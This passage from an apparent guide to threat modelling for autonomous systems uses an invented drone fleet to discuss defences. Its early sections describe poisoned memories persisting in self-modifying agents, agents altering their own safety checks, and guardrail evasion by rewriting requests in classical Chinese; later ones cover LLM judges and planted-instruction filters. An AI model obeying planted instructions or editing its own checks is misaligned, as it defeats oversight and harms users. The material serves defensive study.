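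An attack can persist when the agent saves its effects. Suppose a fraudulent hotel page offers guests a discount for paying into a certain account. If the agent has no lasting memory, the danger ends with the session. An agent that modifies itself may record the account as a useful tip, build it into a payment tool, or use the successful booking as training data. It can then keep sending payments to the fraudster after the page is deleted.

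The attack reinforces itself if it also affects how the agent judges success. The discount makes bookings look cheaper, so the agent rates the tip highly and uses it more. Lin and colleagues describe a similar loop in which a poisoned memory corrupts the choice of training examples. The retrained model is worse at recognising poisoned data and lets more of it into the next round of training. They cite experiments in which malicious instructions became more entrenched as an agent evolved.

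It becomes inherited when later versions or other agents receive the result. The travel agent's successor may receive the new payment tool because the tool has a good record, or every agent in the company may get it through a shared library. Lin and colleagues call the tendency to keep useful but dangerous tools a "capability ratchet". Deleting the original note would not remove the tool, so the company has to trace everything the agent made from that note.

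Self-design worries them most. They describe each change with an equation that, in slightly simpler symbols, is

θ' = f(θ, h, r),

where θ is everything in the agent that can change, h is what happened in the last round, r is the feedback, and f is the rule for changing. The drone's drift detector has the same form, with b as the only thing that changes and a fixed rule for updating it. In a self-designing agent, parts of f belong to θ. It is as though false readings could alter α, τ and the second alarm as well as the baseline. A safety check inside the agent then becomes one more thing the agent can change to get better feedback.

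Lin and colleagues compared OpenClaw, which adds self-modification to a more ordinary agent, with Hermes, which they describe as designed around self-modification. Hermes exposed 3.5 times as many combinations in the matrix as OpenClaw did. The researchers used 40 attacks on confidentiality, integrity, availability and privacy, and all 40 persisted through Hermes's self-modification process. Its security scanner blocked only one. The two results presumably measure different things, since an attack that the scanner had blocked shouldn't also have persisted.

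The tests partly fill a gap left by Xu and Chen, who had inferred from OpenClaw's documentation that planted text could survive between tasks. They also show that a team has to check whether the agent's changes to itself go through the system's scanner, not just record that the scanner exists. However, a saved instruction causes harm only if it influences a later action. The 40 attacks were chosen for the study, so the 100% rate doesn't predict what would happen with a random malicious web page.

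Lin and colleagues say that developers can't precisely reverse changes to a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Developers can restore a copy saved before the attack, but they lose everything the model has learned since. If the travel company discovers the fraud after 30 daily updates, it may have to discard 30 days of useful learning to remove one bad lesson. It also needs to identify the last clean copy.

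### Learning as a defence

A system that can't learn has the opposite weakness, because attackers can keep using a method that works. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem at the security company Sangfor. Its guardrail is a small language model that checks what people ask a larger model and what it answers. When someone found a new way around the guardrail, staff had to study the method, label examples, retrain the guardrail and release a new version. They spent 40 to 90 hours on each threat and could handle only three or four a month.

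Since April 2026, Sangfor has made these updates mainly with a system called SESG (Self-Evolving Safety Guardrails), which looks for two kinds of failure. In the first, an attack disguises a familiar harmful request, for example by rewriting it in classical Chinese or mathematical symbols. In the second, the wording is ordinary but the subject is new to the guardrail. For example, a bank noticed that requests for help with gambling were getting through.

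To find new subjects, SESG turns each conversation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculates its average distance from the ten most similar training examples. A conversation counts as unusual if this distance is greater than that of 99% of the training examples. SESG groups unusual conversations and sends a group to human reviewers only once it contains at least 30 conversations. The reviewers decide whether the group shows a new kind of harm, a harmless change in what people talk about, or noise.

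Once a threat is confirmed, three software agents take over. The first generates about 4,000 harmful and harmless examples. It includes harmless ones because a guardrail trained only on harmful requests in classical Chinese might learn to block everything written in it. The second agent checks the examples and selects more of the kind the current guardrail gets wrong, depending on whether it mostly misses harmful requests or blocks too many harmless ones. The third retrains the guardrail, examines the result and decides what to do next.

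SESG shipped guardrail updates for 14 of 15 new threat scenarios in two months, roughly twice the old rate. Each update took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work. In tests on six new threats, the updated guardrail, with 1.7 billion parameters, outperformed fixed guardrails with up to 9 billion and kept its general ability to screen conversations. This is strong evidence that learning can improve security against threats that people can recognise and describe.

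Ming and colleagues say the system still needs people to confirm each threat before an update begins and to take over when the system can't complete the update. New disguises are too varied for reliable automatic detection, so Sangfor's staff collect at least 30 examples of each from customers, security forums, research papers and their own tests. The 16 to 24 hours presumably don't include the time before anyone notices the threat.

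SESG may miss a new kind of request that an attacker uses only a dozen times, because that is too few to form a group of 30, although a customer might still report it. An attacker could also send many odd but harmless requests, hoping that reviewers will approve them as a threat and so teach the guardrail to block legitimate users. After each update, SESG adds what it has learned to the examples that define normal conversation, so a reviewer's mistake could make similar conversations look familiar and harder to find later.

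Because of the human confirmation, SESG probably falls outside Lin and colleagues' definition of a self-evolving agent, which decides for itself when to change. SESG's success is therefore compatible with their warning about unsupervised agents. The drone fleet is closer to those agents in this respect, because nobody approves the nightly update before all 20 drones receive it.

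## Deciding where to put defences

Having a person approve each nightly update would block one route through the drone fleet. By now the company will have found dozens of others, and it can't afford to block them all. It has to work out which matter most and where one defence would block several.

### Ranking paths and finding shared links

For each path in its dependency graph, the team can estimate how many attempts to expect in a year, how often an attempt would succeed, and how much harm one success would do. Multiplying the three gives a rough score. In this invented example, harm runs from 0 to 100.

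| Path | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Harm | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A false satellite signal sends a drone over the school | 2 | 0.18 | 50 | 18 |
| An object on a landing spot stops a delivery | 100 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 |
| A caller tricks the supervisor into diverting a drone | 5 | 0.1 | 10 | 5 |
| An altered model on the server misdirects all 20 drones | 0.1 | 0.5 | 100 | 5 |

The ranking puts a nuisance above an attack that could bring down the whole fleet because the nuisance happens so often, so the company should set a separate limit for the worst harms and deal with any path that exceeds it, whatever its score. The attempts per year are also mostly guesswork, and with one false signal a year instead of two, the top two rows would tie. Attackers respond to defences too, so the team should redo the ranking after each change. In Schneier's example of the safe, a higher price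 for bribes only made threats the cheapest attack.

Next, the team looks for links that many paths share, and checks what a defence at each link would depend on. In the graph fragment drawn earlier, all six paths pass from the planner to a flight over the school. A separate unit on each drone that overrides the planner at the school's boundary could block all six, depending on where it gets its position. If it uses the satellite receiver, it will stop a diversion ordered by a deceived supervisor but not one caused by a false signal.

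A radio beacon on the school roof would turn drones away even if they didn't know their position. But someone could copy the beacon, carry the copy around and turn away deliveries all over town.

### Two repairs for one attack

The false signal had a 0.18 chance of sending a drone over the school unnoticed. The company is considering two repairs. One is a better detector, which would halve the chance that the drone accepts the false position. The other is to show the supervisor a second position from an independent source, such as radio masts that time the drone's transmissions. The supervisor's chance of missing an incursion would then fall from 0.9 to its old value of 0.2.

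| Repair | Drone accepts false position | Planner enters forbidden area | Supervisor misses it | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| Better detector | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Independent position | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.02 |

The attack enters through the receiver, in the system layer, but the better repair is in the user layer. The company already had a good safeguard there, but the attack disabled it by putting the same false position on the screen. Restoring that safeguard cuts the risk by a factor of 4.5. To do as well alone, the detector would have to cut acceptance from 0.5 to about 0.11. The receiver's engineers would probably still propose the detector, because the receiver is under attack and they know how to improve it.

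The second source has to be independent of the first. Masts that set their clocks by satellite might go wrong along with the drone. If that happened in one in ten attacks, the supervisor's miss rate would be 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.27, and the attack would succeed with probability 0.054 instead of 0.04.

The benefit could also shrink if the supervisor comes to trust the new display and watches it less closely. Once the miss rate passes 0.45, the detector would have been the better choice. Installing both repairs makes inattention more likely, because the detector leaves the supervisor with fewer incursions to notice. If the miss rate then doubled to 0.4, the two repairs together would give 0.25 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.04, no better than the masts alone with an attentive supervisor. The company could occasionally stage an incursion to check whether the supervisor is still watching the display.

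### Cost and side effects

Suppose the detector costs £4,000 and the masts cost £30,000. The detector removes more risk per pound, but if the company has decided that the chance must be below 0.05, it needs the masts. The two reductions also can't simply be added together. The detector alone removes 0.09 and the masts alone remove 0.14, but the sum, 0.23, is more than the whole risk. Once the masts are in place, the detector removes only another 0.02, so the team should compare combinations of repairs instead of assessing each one separately.

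A defence's side effects can matter more than the price of the equipment. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates attacks on software agents, tested PIGuard, a filter for planted instructions, on an agent running DeepSeek-v4-Pro. Without the filter, a fixed set of attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time. The filter reduced that to zero, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 89.5% to 54.4%. Attacks that AutoDojo adapted to the defence still succeeded 8.2% of the time. Most owners would probably switch such a filter off, and an attacker could wait until they did.

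A single success rate is also little help in choosing which layer to strengthen. *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (Han, 2026) separates four outcomes of an attack on a software agent: the language model refuses, the malicious content gets only partly through, the software around the model blocks the action, or the attack succeeds. Two hypothetical agents might each let through 10 attacks out of 100. In the first, the model refuses 85 and the software blocks 5 of the remaining 15. In the second, the model refuses 15 and the software blocks 75 of the remaining 85. The first agent needs better blocking, while the second needs a model that recognises more attacks.

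### Defence in depth

Defence in depth means placing several defences so that an attack has to get past all of them. It works only if the defences fail for different reasons, so a second satellite receiver adds little against a false signal that fools the first.

Ge (2026), in *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems*, tested a defence with four layers for software agents. The first is a sandbox, which limits what the agent's programs can reach on the computer. The second is a judge, a separate language model that compares each action with the task the agent was given. The third makes agents prove to one another that they have permission for what they ask. The fourth is a log that programs can add to but not alter, which can't stop an attack but helps people reconstruct it. In a test of 100 actions, the complete system stopped 96% of attacks. It added a median delay of about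 980 milliseconds, all but about 18 milliseconds of which came from the judge.

Ge's tests of the judges show that two similar defences can miss many of the same attacks. On 457 attacks written in Chinese, one judge, Qwen3.5-9B, missed 3.5% and another, GPT-4o-mini, missed 7.0%. If their mistakes were independent, both would miss about 0.25%, or one attack. When Ge had the system block an action only if both judges objected, it stopped 91.9% of attacks. At least one judge must therefore have objected to 96.5 + 93.0 − 91.9 = 97.6%, so both missed 2.4%, or about 11 attacks. This is about ten times the number expected from independent mistakes, presumably because some malicious actions look like part of the task to any language model.

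When both judges had to object to block an action, they blocked only 1.9% of harmless actions. Based on the same figures, the pair would stop 97.6% of attacks if one objection were enough, but would also block about 35% of harmless actions, since Qwen3.5-9B alone blocked 34.1%.

Even a low false alarm rate matters when attacks are rare. GPT-4o-mini blocked 3.2% of harmless actions. Among 10,000 actions that include 100 attacks, it would block 93 attacks and about 317 harmless actions, so fewer than a quarter of its alarms would be real. Anyone reviewing those alarms would soon expect them to be false.

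Adding a different kind of defence helps more than adding a second judge. The judges did worse on malicious plug-ins, such as one that summarises documents as requested but also sends a copy to a stranger. The action mostly fits the task, so a judge may allow it. A sandbox that blocks outside connections would stop the copy from being sent, whatever the task. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested a similar mix of defences on groups of agents: signed messages, filtered inputs, restricted permissions and a monitor for unusual behaviour. Together they cut the success rate of planted instructions from 31.2% to 4.2% and increased running time by 4.7%.

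Ge assumed an attacker who doesn't know which judge is in use and doesn't adjust to it. Given AutoDojo's results, a company should expect a determined attacker to succeed more than 4% of the time.

### Defences that open new weaknesses

A defence can close one path of attack and open another, sometimes in a different layer. *Control and Cryptosystem Co-Design for Encrypted Nonlinear Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) describes a server that coordinates a fleet without decrypting its data. Each machine sends encrypted measurements, the server calculates commands from them, and the machines decrypt the results. A thief who broke into the server would learn nothing about where the machines are. But every machine holds the same secret key, a limitation the paper acknowledges, so the fleet's secrecy depends on its least protected machine. If the drone company used this design, a thief could try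 to take the key from any of its 20 drones, which land in strangers' gardens and are harder to guard than a server.

Encryption of this kind also takes time, and each calculation has to finish before the next command is due. A company that chose stronger settings without checking the timing might destabilise the flight. The team should therefore add each proposed defence's keys, inputs and delays to the dependency graph and trace the paths again.

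### Encryption keys from shared motion

Some defences use what happens in one layer to protect another. Control layer security, which TAS-S researchers developed, makes encryption keys from the movements of drones flying together. The researchers wanted keys that depended on neither hard calculations nor a radio channel. Ordinary encryption relies on the assumption that attackers can't complete certain calculations in time, and keys made from a radio channel fail if an attacker disrupts the channel or controls the reflections.

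The method relies on the fact that a drone's path doesn't reveal its full motion. A four-rotor drone can turn to face another way without leaving its path, so an observer who knows only the path can't tell which way it is facing. In the notation used earlier, the observer sees y = Cx plus noise, where x is the drone's full state and C discards part of it.

In *Control Layer Secret Key Generations for Autonomous Systems*, Wei and Gonzalez Villarreal (2023) describe how two drones can generate a shared secret key from their movements. The drones first run a cooperative control program that keeps them on their planned paths while giving them small, closely matching random movements, for instance in heading. Each drone measures its own movements and turns them into bits, which the two then correct and compress as they would for a key made from a radio channel. They use the key to encrypt their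 messages and repeat the process when they need another.

The quality of the key depends on the correlation ρ between the two drones' movements, which is 1 when they match perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. If the movements follow a bell curve and are coded in the same simple way as radio channels, the share of matching bits is 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π. A correlation of 0.8 gives about 80% matching bits, and 0.95 gives about 90%. Wei and Gonzalez Villarreal found that a suitable control program can bring the correlation close to 1.

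The 90% agreement mentioned earlier comes from tests in *Control layer security* (Wei and Guo, 2024). In those tests, even an eavesdropper who knew both the drones' paths and their control system couldn't work out the hidden movements or the keys.

If the 90% refers to individual bits, as is usual for such methods, about 13 bits in every 128 will differ, and the drones must correct them before using the key. Information theory shows that, at this error rate, they must reveal at least about 0.47 bits for each bit of the key, or 60 out of 128. They would therefore need to start with about 240 bits to end up with 128 secret ones, which is quite practical if they fly together for long enough.

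The evidence covers two cooperating drones and a simplified, linear model of flight. The eavesdropper also had to infer the movements from the path, but someone with a good telephoto lens might film which way a drone is tilting. The delivery drones fly separate routes, so they have no shared motion to use. A company with a formation of survey drones could consider the method, but should compare it with conventional ways of sharing keys in a group. *Securely Scaling Autonomy* (2026) evaluated one of these, Messaging Layer Security, for groups of drones.

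Control layer security also creates a new path between layers. Guo, Wei and colleagues (2023) point out in *Control layer security* that the security of the data channel now depends on the drones' estimates of their physical state. An attacker who disturbs a gyroscope could previously affect only the flight, but could now stop two drones from agreeing on a key. Jamming can't spoil the movements from which the drones make the key, but it can still block messages encrypted with that key.

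### Coordinating defences across a network

Defences can interfere with each other. For example, one program may cut a connection that another needs for an update. *Continuous Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems of Systems* (Vogel and Langendörfer, 2025) proposes a coordination layer that monitors current risks and selects which countermeasures to switch on, adjust or switch off. A second, slower layer learns from those decisions and revises the policies behind them. The proposal is conceptual, so its value depends on whether someone can build a coordinator that works during an attack.

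Stadler, Vierhauser and colleagues (2025) built and tested something similar, *SAFER-D*, for networks of computers arranged in tiers. If a single computer at the top decides how all the others respond, those below cannot respond when an attack cuts them off. SAFER-D therefore runs on every computer and gives each one two MAPE-K loops (cycles of monitoring, analysis, planning and execution). The local loop responds to what that computer detects, and the global loop takes account of how the others are responding. If an attack disables a computer in a middle tier, those still connected to one another form subgroups and continue to coordinate.

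The test network had eight computers in four tiers and imitated a network that a maker of injection moulding machines runs for its customers. The simulated threat was a flood of messages meant to overwhelm a computer. Stadler and colleagues defined three levels of response: ordinary monitoring, limiting the rate of traffic, and blocking it entirely. Every ten seconds, each computer queried its neighbours for their levels and adopted the strictest one reported.

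They triggered 700 changes of level, 100 for each of seven computers, and the top computer took a median of about 345 milliseconds to follow. They also shut down each of the seven computers 50 times. The remaining computers took about 4.5 seconds to form subgroups, including a fixed 3-second wait for a reply. Every adaptation was correct. The reusable parts took 21 hours to write, and fitting them to this network took about another 4.5 hours.

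These times start when a check begins. Checks were ten seconds apart, so almost ten more seconds could have passed before the check that revealed an attack. Including that wait, a drone flying at 10 metres a second would travel up to about 145 metres before the subgroups formed. The researchers also triggered the responses themselves, so the test doesn't show how reliably the system recognises a flood.

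A more serious gap is that the failed computers went silent, whereas a compromised one might send false reports. Because each computer adopts the strictest level reported to it, one false report could spread until the whole network was blocking traffic. In the drone fleet, one stolen drone might cut the supervisor off from the other 19. Stadler and colleagues chose the strictest level for speed and suggest involving a person where time is less critical. The drone company could require reports from two drones before the fleet blocked anything, but two stolen drones would defeat that rule, and the fleet would react more slowly to a real attack.

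### Scoring individual defences

With hundreds of published defences to choose from, a small company needs some way to shorten the list. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues propose the Autonomous Systems Adversarial Defense Score, or AS-ADS, which rates a defence from 0 to 1 on each of four criteria. Real-time capability (R) ranges from processing data only in batches to keeping up on the vehicle's own hardware. Adaptability (A) is how well the defence copes with new attacks. Interpretability (I) is whether people can see why it raised an alarm, and efficiency (E) is how little computing it needs. The score is

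AS-ADS = 5 × (R + A + I + E)/4,

rounded to the nearest half.

Lopez Pellicer and colleagues scored 30 defence methods, and only one got a 5. It uses the surrounding scene to find a deceptive patch in a picture, then covers the patch and fills in the gap, all within 11 milliseconds and on less than a watt. Another method, which scored 2, cleans pictures with a diffusion model, the kind of network that generates images. It takes 2.3 seconds per picture, during which a drone moving at 10 metres a second would fly 23 metres.

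Half of the 30 methods scored 4 or more. These were 11 of the 15 designed for autonomous systems and 4 of the 15 from general computer vision. The first group of 15 averaged about 3.8 and the second about 2.7, which is roughly the gap one would expect because the score rewards suitability for vehicles. The scores rest partly on expert judgement and on papers that used different data and attacks, and two are lower in the main table than the appendix ratings imply, so a difference of half a point probably means little.

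Because the formula averages the four criteria, a high score on one can make up for a failure on another. A defence that works only in batches would get 0 for R, but with full marks elsewhere it would average 3.75, which rounds to 4, even though a drone could never use it in flight. The company should set a minimum for each criterion before looking at the average. It should check separately how many attacks the defence stops, because none of the four criteria measures that directly.

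AS-ADS rates each defence alone, so it can't show whether two of them would fail together. Two methods that score 4.5 may both use the same camera image, so glare that blinds the camera would defeat both. A lower-scoring method that checks whether the drone's movement is physically possible might add more protection than a second camera method. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues found that defences rarely extend beyond perception to planning or control, so a company that bought only the highest scorers could end up with several defences for the camera and none for the motors. The radio masts that cut the risk of a flight over the school from 0.18 to 0.04 wouldn't appear on the list, because they help a supervisor and leave the drone's models and sensors unchanged.

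## Checking and updating the threat model

Once the drone company has chosen its defences, somebody has to decide whether the threat model behind them is good enough. This might be the operations director, who didn't write the model and isn't a security expert. Many companies would give the director little guidance. Sion, Verreydt and Yskout (2023), in *Threat modeling in Dutch organizations*, interviewed 13 practitioners at seven organisations and found no strict criteria for when an analysis was finished. Sessions usually ended when nobody had anything new to add, or when the team had covered every part of the diagram. The practitioners valued the discussion more than the document, and one said, "You can't really do anything wrong." That view doesn't help a director who has to accept or reject the model.

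### Four tests for a finished model

The director can apply these tests by reading the document and asking questions.

| Test | How to apply it | A failure in the document |
|---|---|---|
| Every boundary has an owner | Pick a data flow that crosses a trust boundary and look for one person's name | "Radio link: engineering and operations" |
| Every assumption has an alarm | Ask who or what would notice if it became false, and how soon | "We assume the masts' clocks are right", with nothing after it |
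| Every serious harm has a route back to an entry point | Start at the harm and follow the arrows backwards | "Drone hits a person. Severity: high. Safeguard: supervisor" |
| At least one path starts in each layer | Count the paths by the layer where they begin | Forty paths, all of which begin at a sensor or a radio |

A threat model can name an owner in every row and still leave a boundary between layers without one. If the navigation engineer owns each drone's copy of the navigation model and the server administrator owns the nightly update, nobody may be responsible for checking a new version as it passes from the server to the drones. The owner of a boundary also needs the authority to stop anything that crosses it.

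Assumptions tend to get less attention than threats. *The Role of Diversity in Cybersecurity Risk Analysis* (2022) notes that analysts get little support in defining assumptions, judging their quality or managing them. Some are easy to monitor. For example, the company can check its assumption that satellite positions are right against the radio masts. Others can become false without anyone noticing. If a thief copies the server's key, the original still works. For assumptions like this, the director could accept a time limit instead of an alarm, such as a new key every month, so that a stolen copy works for a month at most.

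The entry about a drone hitting a person is inadequate because it doesn't explain how the accident would happen. Without that explanation, the director can't see that the supervisor's screen might depend on the same false signal as the drone.

The graph fragment used earlier to trace threats to the school fails the test on layers because its paths begin only in the system layer, with the satellite signals, or in the user layer, with the supervisor. None begin in operations, such as with a change to the model on the server, or in the wider world, such as with a faked video that persuades the regulator to ground the fleet.

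A team that knows about this test could pass it by inventing a weak path for each empty layer. The director can guard against this by discussing one path from each layer with someone who works in that layer. A practitioner whom Sion and colleagues interviewed said that machine operators fell asleep during formal risk assessments, but could describe in great detail what might happen if someone else got behind their controls.

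### How many threats people miss

A document can pass all four tests and still leave out most of the threats. In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen had 41 master's students, in ten teams, apply STRIDE to an online newspaper system. Two experts checked the results against a catalogue of known threats. The average team worked 25.1 hours and found 21.1 correct threats, but reported 4.9 false ones and missed 38.7. On average, 81% of the threats a team reported were correct (precision), but the team found only 36% of the applicable threats (recall).

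Each correct threat took about 33 minutes to find, excluding write-up time. Teams found between 8 and 53 threats, and those that spent longer didn't find more. Teams that rated the search as harder tended to find more, though the students generally seemed unaware of how much they had missed. Ten teams are too few to confirm this pattern, but a director might reasonably worry about a team that found the analysis easy. Teams most often missed denial-of-service threats, which for a delivery company include anything that grounds the drones.

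The true recall may be lower still, because the experts could count a threat as missed only if it was in their catalogue.

*Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared* (2018) reports a controlled experiment that tested whether it is better to examine the parts of a system one at a time or in interacting pairs. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2022) repeated the experiment with 45 students, nearly all in teams of two. The table gives averages per team.

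| Experiment | Method | Correct threats | False threats | Precision | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared* | Parts alone | 14.3 | 14.2 | 0.62 | 3.5 |
| | Interacting pairs | 11.6 | 15 | 0.58 | 3.95 |
| Mbaka and Tuma | Parts alone | 5.33 | 11.25 | 0.40 | 2.27 |
| | Interacting pairs | 5.90 | 9.50 | 0.43 | 1.91 |

Neither experiment found a significant difference between the methods in precision or in correct threats per hour. The original found one in recall, which Mbaka and Tuma didn't measure. Their teams did worse than the original teams, perhaps because they were smaller and had about half as much time. The marking was also strict, since a threat counted as false if the team left out its description or assumptions. Two teams found no correct threats, and another listed 70, of which 63 were false, so a long list is poor evidence of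 a thorough analysis.

Professionals might do better than students, although Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues found in *Finding security threats that matter* that security expertise had only a small effect on quality in two industrial case studies. They compared two methods that found threats at the same rate. The one that considered risk from the start found twice as many high-priority threats, so the director should look at which threats the team found as well as how many.

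None of these studies compared a layered analysis with an unlayered one, so they don't show whether sorting a system into rings helps people find more threats. The comparison between single parts and pairs comes closest, but it doesn't separately count threats that cross layers, such as from a sensor to a supervisor. A direct test would give two groups the same drone fleet to analyze and show the rings to only one of them. Markers would then count the cross-layer threats each group found, without being told which group had seen the rings.

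### Comparing independent analyses

The director can estimate how many threats the model is missing by having two teams analyse the same system separately. Suppose one team finds 30 valid threats, the other finds 24, and 18 are on both lists. The second team found 18 of the first team's 30, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all the threats, the total is 24/0.6 = 40. Together the teams found 30 + 24 − 18 = 36, so about four threats were missed by both.

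The estimate assumes that the teams work independently and that every threat is equally easy to find. If another 20 threats are so unfamiliar that neither team would think of them, the calculation still gives 40. The estimate is therefore more useful for detecting a bad analysis than for confirming that an analysis is good. If the lists had only six threats in common, the estimate would be 30 × 24/6 = 120, and the director should send the model back.

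People seem to agree more about whether a threat is valid than about how serious it is. The two experts who marked the newspaper analyses disagreed on fewer than 4% of 260 threats, although they had first settled together which threats applied. By contrast, in *Towards a More Systematic Approach to Secure Systems Design and Analysis* (2013), 39 experts ranked ways of attacking a system by difficulty. Most thought one attack was fairly easy, but a single expert might have given it any of the ten possible ranks.

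The director should ask for the individual estimates behind a score. If five engineers put an attack's chance of success at 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8, the average of 0.28 matches none of their estimates, and the engineer who said 0.8 may know something the others don't.

### Help from language models

A language model can produce another list of threats with little effort. *AegisShield* (2025) compares the output of its threat-modelling tool, which uses generative AI, with the threats in 15 published case studies, using a numerical measure of similarity in meaning. The number of close matches ranged from 32 to 254 per case study. A match shows that the tool can produce the kind of threat that experts publish, but not whether it would find threats the experts overlooked.

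*LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (2025) tested several models on threats to 5G phone networks. Almost all of them classified eavesdropping on one internal connection as information disclosure only, and did not identify the spoofing and tampering it could lead to. Such follow-on threats matter most when tracing threats between layers. The models included Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is now well behind the best, so current models may do better.

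*Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026) tested eight language models in 52 configurations and found that those adapted to telecommunications or cybersecurity didn't consistently beat their general-purpose counterparts at STRIDE classification. The method of choosing each next word also affected the results, and some outputs were invalid. A team that uses such a model should record its settings and run it more than once.

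Methods designed for systems that contain language models have gaps too. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) applies three such methods to a small company's software for reading customers' e-mails and writing market reports. It checks the results against a standard list of ten risks, nine of which were relevant. One method covered three of the nine, and the other two covered four each. All three missed the same five: weaknesses from suppliers, unsafe handling of the model's output, giving the model too much power to act, leaks of its hidden instructions, and misinformation.

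Seven of the company's developers then read a report on the results. They gave all three methods their lowest scores for finding threats that involve people, and said that adopting one would require clear ownership and links to their usual task lists. The results cover only one system, and the developers hadn't used the methods themselves. Still, the gaps are mostly where one would expect them in a model that covers only the machine. The director should ask somebody to analyse suppliers and users separately, whatever tool the team has used.

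### Why a finished model goes stale

In *Threat modeling at run time*, Van Landuyt, Pasquale and colleagues observe that teams usually analyse a system once and rarely revise the analysis as the system changes, because doing so takes too much time and money. In their example of a ship, a smuggler who wants to locate a container might attack the port's management system while the ship is docked, whereas false distress signals could lure the ship off course only when it is at sea. If the owners later install a wireless network for the crew, the original diagram won't show this new route for attackers.

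The diagram may have been out of date from the start. Sion and colleagues found that many teams had old documentation or none, and that team members sometimes learned about parts of their own system during the session. The practitioners overwhelmingly agreed they should repeat the analysis periodically, but they had no strict process even for following up the threats they had already found.

It helps to decide in advance which events will reopen the model. For the drone company, the list could look like this.

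| Event | What to check again |
|---|---|
| A new kind of navigation model | Assumptions about what the camera can recognise, and earlier test results |
| A new supplier, or one that stops issuing updates | Who can change the part, and who owns that boundary |
| A new device, program or connection | Data flows and trust boundaries |
| A new town or route | Which threats apply there, and the distances to schools |
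| More drones per supervisor, or slower responses to alerts | The supervisor's miss rate |
| A newly published weakness or method of attack | Every part that shares the weakness |
| A failed assumption, an attack or a near miss | Every path that relied on the assumption or safeguard |
| A defence added or removed | Shared causes, keys and delays |
| A new law or a ruling by the regulator | Who can stop flights, and who is liable |

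A new kind of model deserves a full review even if it does the same job as the old one. Sheh and colleagues compare two machines that catch a ball. One calculates the ball's path from the laws of physics, while the other learned by practice. Engineers could adapt the first for use on the Moon by changing its value for gravity. The second would have to learn again, and nobody could tell whether some of its behaviour still relied on the Earth's gravity. A list of risks written for one machine would therefore be a poor guide to the other.

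The company can't fully review every nightly update, so it needs limits within which an update can go ahead without a full review. For example, it could require a review if accuracy on a fixed set of pictures falls by more than one percentage point. It should measure the fall from the last version that people reviewed, because comparing each version only with the previous night's would allow the same slow drift that an adaptive detector allows.

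Changes in how people behave are easy to miss because nobody announces them. Unlike a supplier that replaces a part, a supervisor who stops reading alerts doesn't send a notice. The company has to measure this kind of behavior regularly, and should also schedule a full review that takes place even if none of the listed events seems to have happened.

### Threat modelling at run time

Van Landuyt and colleagues propose generating the diagram automatically from the running system, using its code, its configuration and records of which parts communicate. Software could then look for new threats whenever the diagram changed, and perhaps switch on a defence. They present this as a research agenda and list several unsolved problems, including how to tell whether a generated diagram is complete.

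*Sustainable Adaptive Security* (Pasquale, Ramkumar and colleagues, 2023) shows how software could monitor the assumptions that keep a home with a smart lock secure, including that the Wi-Fi password is long enough and that trusted devices won't let a stranger in. When an unknown device joins the network, a logic program searches for a sequence of events that would break the rule against unauthorised entry. It finds one in which the tenant leaves, the device opens the lock and an outsider walks in. The system can then stop that device from opening the lock.

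Blocking an unknown device might be wrong, since it could be the tenant's new speaker, so the system has to ask the tenant. If unknown devices keep appearing, blocking each one doesn't fix the underlying problem, which may be a weak password. Pasquale and colleagues expect that an engineer would have to choose the new password rule, because a tenant may not know how long a password should be. The example is only an illustration, so it doesn't show how tenants would respond to such questions.

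*Bridging safety and security in complex systems* (Pekaric, Groner and colleagues, 2026) describes a more developed system, SAFT-GT, which is a set of programs that builds on the attack-fault trees outlined by Witte and colleagues. It works inside a drone's MAPE-K loop. The programs record which software components are running and how they exchange data, list the packages those components depend on, and search a public database for known vulnerabilities in them. They turn the vulnerabilities into attack trees, which they attach to fault trees that engineers have drawn by hand. Another program calculates the average time until each hazard occurs and stores it where the drone's planning software can use it.

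To get a time, SAFT-GT starts from a published estimate of the probability p that somebody will exploit a given vulnerability. It treats this as the probability of an attack within 30 days and assumes a constant rate, which per day is

λ = −ln(1 − p)/30.

The average wait is 1/λ, or about 285 days for p = 0.1. If a second, independent vulnerability with p = 0.2 would cause the same hazard, the rates add and the average wait falls to about 91 days.

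Attackers don't arrive at a constant rate, so Pekaric and colleagues recommend looking only at how the time to failure changes. They write at one point that a decrease means a more secure system, but this must be a slip, because a shorter time to failure is worse.

In a test on the software of a small drone, the programs found 77 known vulnerabilities relevant to one hazard. A full run took about 15 minutes, nearly all of it spent searching the database and listing packages. A change in how the drone's components are connected requires a full run, but a software update or a new list of vulnerabilities requires only part of one. The analysis is fast enough to run daily. But if the delivery drone switches from satellites to its camera in 3 seconds, the analysis would finish far too late, so engineers would have to analyse such changes in advance.

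Seven researchers attended a two-hour workshop for the user study. They knew more about safety than security, and they saw presentations but didn't try the tool. Six rated the overall approach as relevant or very relevant. One rated it as applicable overall and six were neutral, but they answered that question before the presentation on how the trees are combined. According to the paper's abstract, the findings demonstrate effectiveness in real-world applications, but seven opinions can't support that claim.

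The participants also pointed out that attackers use many methods that no database records. False satellite signals, for example, exploit how a receiver works and needn't involve a listed software flaw, so an engineer would have to add that attack by hand. One participant warned that changing a system while it runs makes further attacks possible. Pekaric and colleagues leave attacks on the adaptation mechanism to future work.

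### Vehicle software and its regulation

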